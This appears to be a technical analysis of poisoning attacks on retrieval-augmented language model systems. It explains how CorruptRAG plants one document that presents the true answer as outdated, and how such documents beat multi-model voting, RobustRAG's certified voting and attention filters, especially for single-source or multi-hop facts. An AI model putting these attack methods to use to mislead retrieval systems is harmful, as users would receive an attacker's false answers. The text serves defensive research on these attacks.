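With five planted documents, agreement among the three models was 0.96, and almost every answer was the one the attacker wanted. The companies had trained the models separately, but all three were given the same five false documents. Mohanty and colleagues describe agreement as anti-correlated with correctness, which overstates the pattern, because agreement was almost as high with no planted documents as with five, and lower in between. High agreement therefore shows that the documents are consistent with each other, but not whether they are true.

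Disagreement between the models, which triggers the second search, is a poor warning sign too. On 11 questions with no attack, the system discarded a legitimate document because the models had worded the same fact differently. Mohanty and colleagues also tried weighting the votes by trust, so that two misled models could no longer outvote the third. The system then searched again as intended, but only after discarding the legitimate document, which by then had the lowest trust score.

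The attack success rate (ASR) rose most between one and two planted documents, the same range in which the consistency score changes direction on Natural Questions. The score may partly explain the rise, but Mohanty and colleagues report no results for an undefended system at the same fractions of planted documents, so the rise could simply reflect how language models respond to a second false text.

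RobustRAG protects against planted documents by having the model read each document separately. If the model reads ten documents this way, one planted document can change only one of the ten votes. If three models instead read the same list of documents, the planted document reaches all of them and can change all three votes. Mohanty and colleagues now consider separating the documents the sounder design.

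The theorem doesn't need the honest votes to be statistically independent either. If several honest pages copied the same error, the count includes their wrong votes, and the question doesn't get a certificate. ReliabilityRAG's theorem does assume that its contradiction judge makes independent errors, so its guarantee can fail if an attacker finds wording that causes several errors at once.

Reading the documents one at a time wouldn't have helped in the last row of the table, though, because five planted documents would still produce five false votes.

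### What one document can do

CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, plants one document per question, so it meets the minority assumption whenever the retriever returns three or more documents. The planted document describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. With five documents retrieved, the attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of targets across three datasets and four GPT models, all released in 2024 or earlier. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, also limited to one document, succeeded on 52% to 83%. CorruptRAG's success rate hardly changed when the retriever returned 30 documents instead of five.

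Adding correct texts helped much less against CorruptRAG than against the older attack, PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success from 69% to 14% (the paper's prose gives 1%), but the two versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded on 80% and 81% of targets. A majority of correct documents doesn't protect the answer if the model follows a planted text that claims to correct the others.

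The paper tests four defences, none of which processes the documents separately. RobustRAG, which does, resisted two other one-document attacks fairly well in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, but some attacks probably still succeeded on questions with too few helpful benign passages.

RobustRAG's proof requires the correct answer to lead by more than k' votes, so at least k' + 1 of the honest passages that survive the attack must support it, even if all the others abstain. Withstanding one planted passage therefore takes two supporting passages, and withstanding two takes three.

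Real result lists often don't meet this condition. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports a check of 50 ordinary questions from Natural Questions, in which GPT-4o-mini judged how many of the top five texts supported the answer. For most questions, fewer than three did. A vote over five passages couldn't certify those questions against two planted ones, even though two is a minority of five. The guarantee depends on how many planted documents there are relative to the honest ones that contain the answer, not relative to the whole list.

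Facts that appear in only one document are the hardest case. Suppose a company's store has a single memo on who approved a contract. The model finds the name in the memo and answers "I don't know" for each of the other nine documents. If an attacker plants one document with another name, two responses will give different names. With RobustRAG's usual settings, the threshold for keeping a keyword is then 0.6 mentions, so one mention is enough. Both names reach the model, which has no basis for choosing between them. A stricter threshold of two mentions would remove both names, including the correct one.

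Choudhary and colleagues explicitly assume, for their attention filter, that the benign passages agree and that at least two of them support the correct answer. If only one does, the model may rely on it so heavily that the filter removes it as suspicious. They add that no defence can settle a conflict between one benign document and one planted document without outside evidence.

The same requirement can make the system reject true news. When a company replaces its chief executive, the first article about it may be outnumbered nine to one by older pages. A vote that protects the system from CorruptRAG's false corrections would also reject this true correction. The operator could give more weight to recent documents, but an attacker's document is usually recent as well. Dates would have to come from a source the attacker can't control, such as a publisher's signature.

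### Answers that need two documents

Some questions need facts from more than one document. For example, a user might ask who founded the company that built a certain bridge, when one document names the company and another identifies its founder. A model that reads the documents one at a time can't answer from either, so it abstains on every genuine document. If an attacker plants a document that states a founder's name, it can produce the only vote, and the user gets the attacker's answer. RobustRAG's theorem still holds, because it wouldn't certify this question.

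Letting the model read documents in pairs is only a limited solution, because a planted document appears in many of the pairs. Nine honest documents and one planted document form 45 pairs, nine of which include the planted document. If the correct answer depends on two facts, each stated in a different single document, only one pair contains both, and the planted document could win nine votes to one. If three documents state each fact, nine pairs give the correct answer and the vote is tied. To win, the correct answer needs at least seven honest documents, such as four with one fact and three with the other. These counts assume that the planted document decides every pair it is in, which is the worst case a proof has to cover.

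Published results on questions that need several documents are mixed, and none isolates the effect of reading each document separately. Choudhary and colleagues report that their attention filter had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than RobustRAG's keyword method in every setting on HotpotQA, a dataset designed to need several documents. They attribute this to RobustRAG reading passages separately. But ASR doesn't measure how many questions a system still answers correctly. In Tan and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG answered more than half of the HotpotQA questions correctly under attack, so separate reading doesn't fail on all of them. Some questions may need only one document, and for others the model may supply part of the answer from its training. Cordon-MAS, which also handles each document separately, refused more questions on HotpotQA than on average.

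If a filter removes some documents and one model reads the rest together, the model can still combine two facts, which is difficult when documents are read separately. But if each fact appears in only one document, removing either document makes the question unanswerable. These are also the documents the attention filter looks for, because an honest answer draws on them most.
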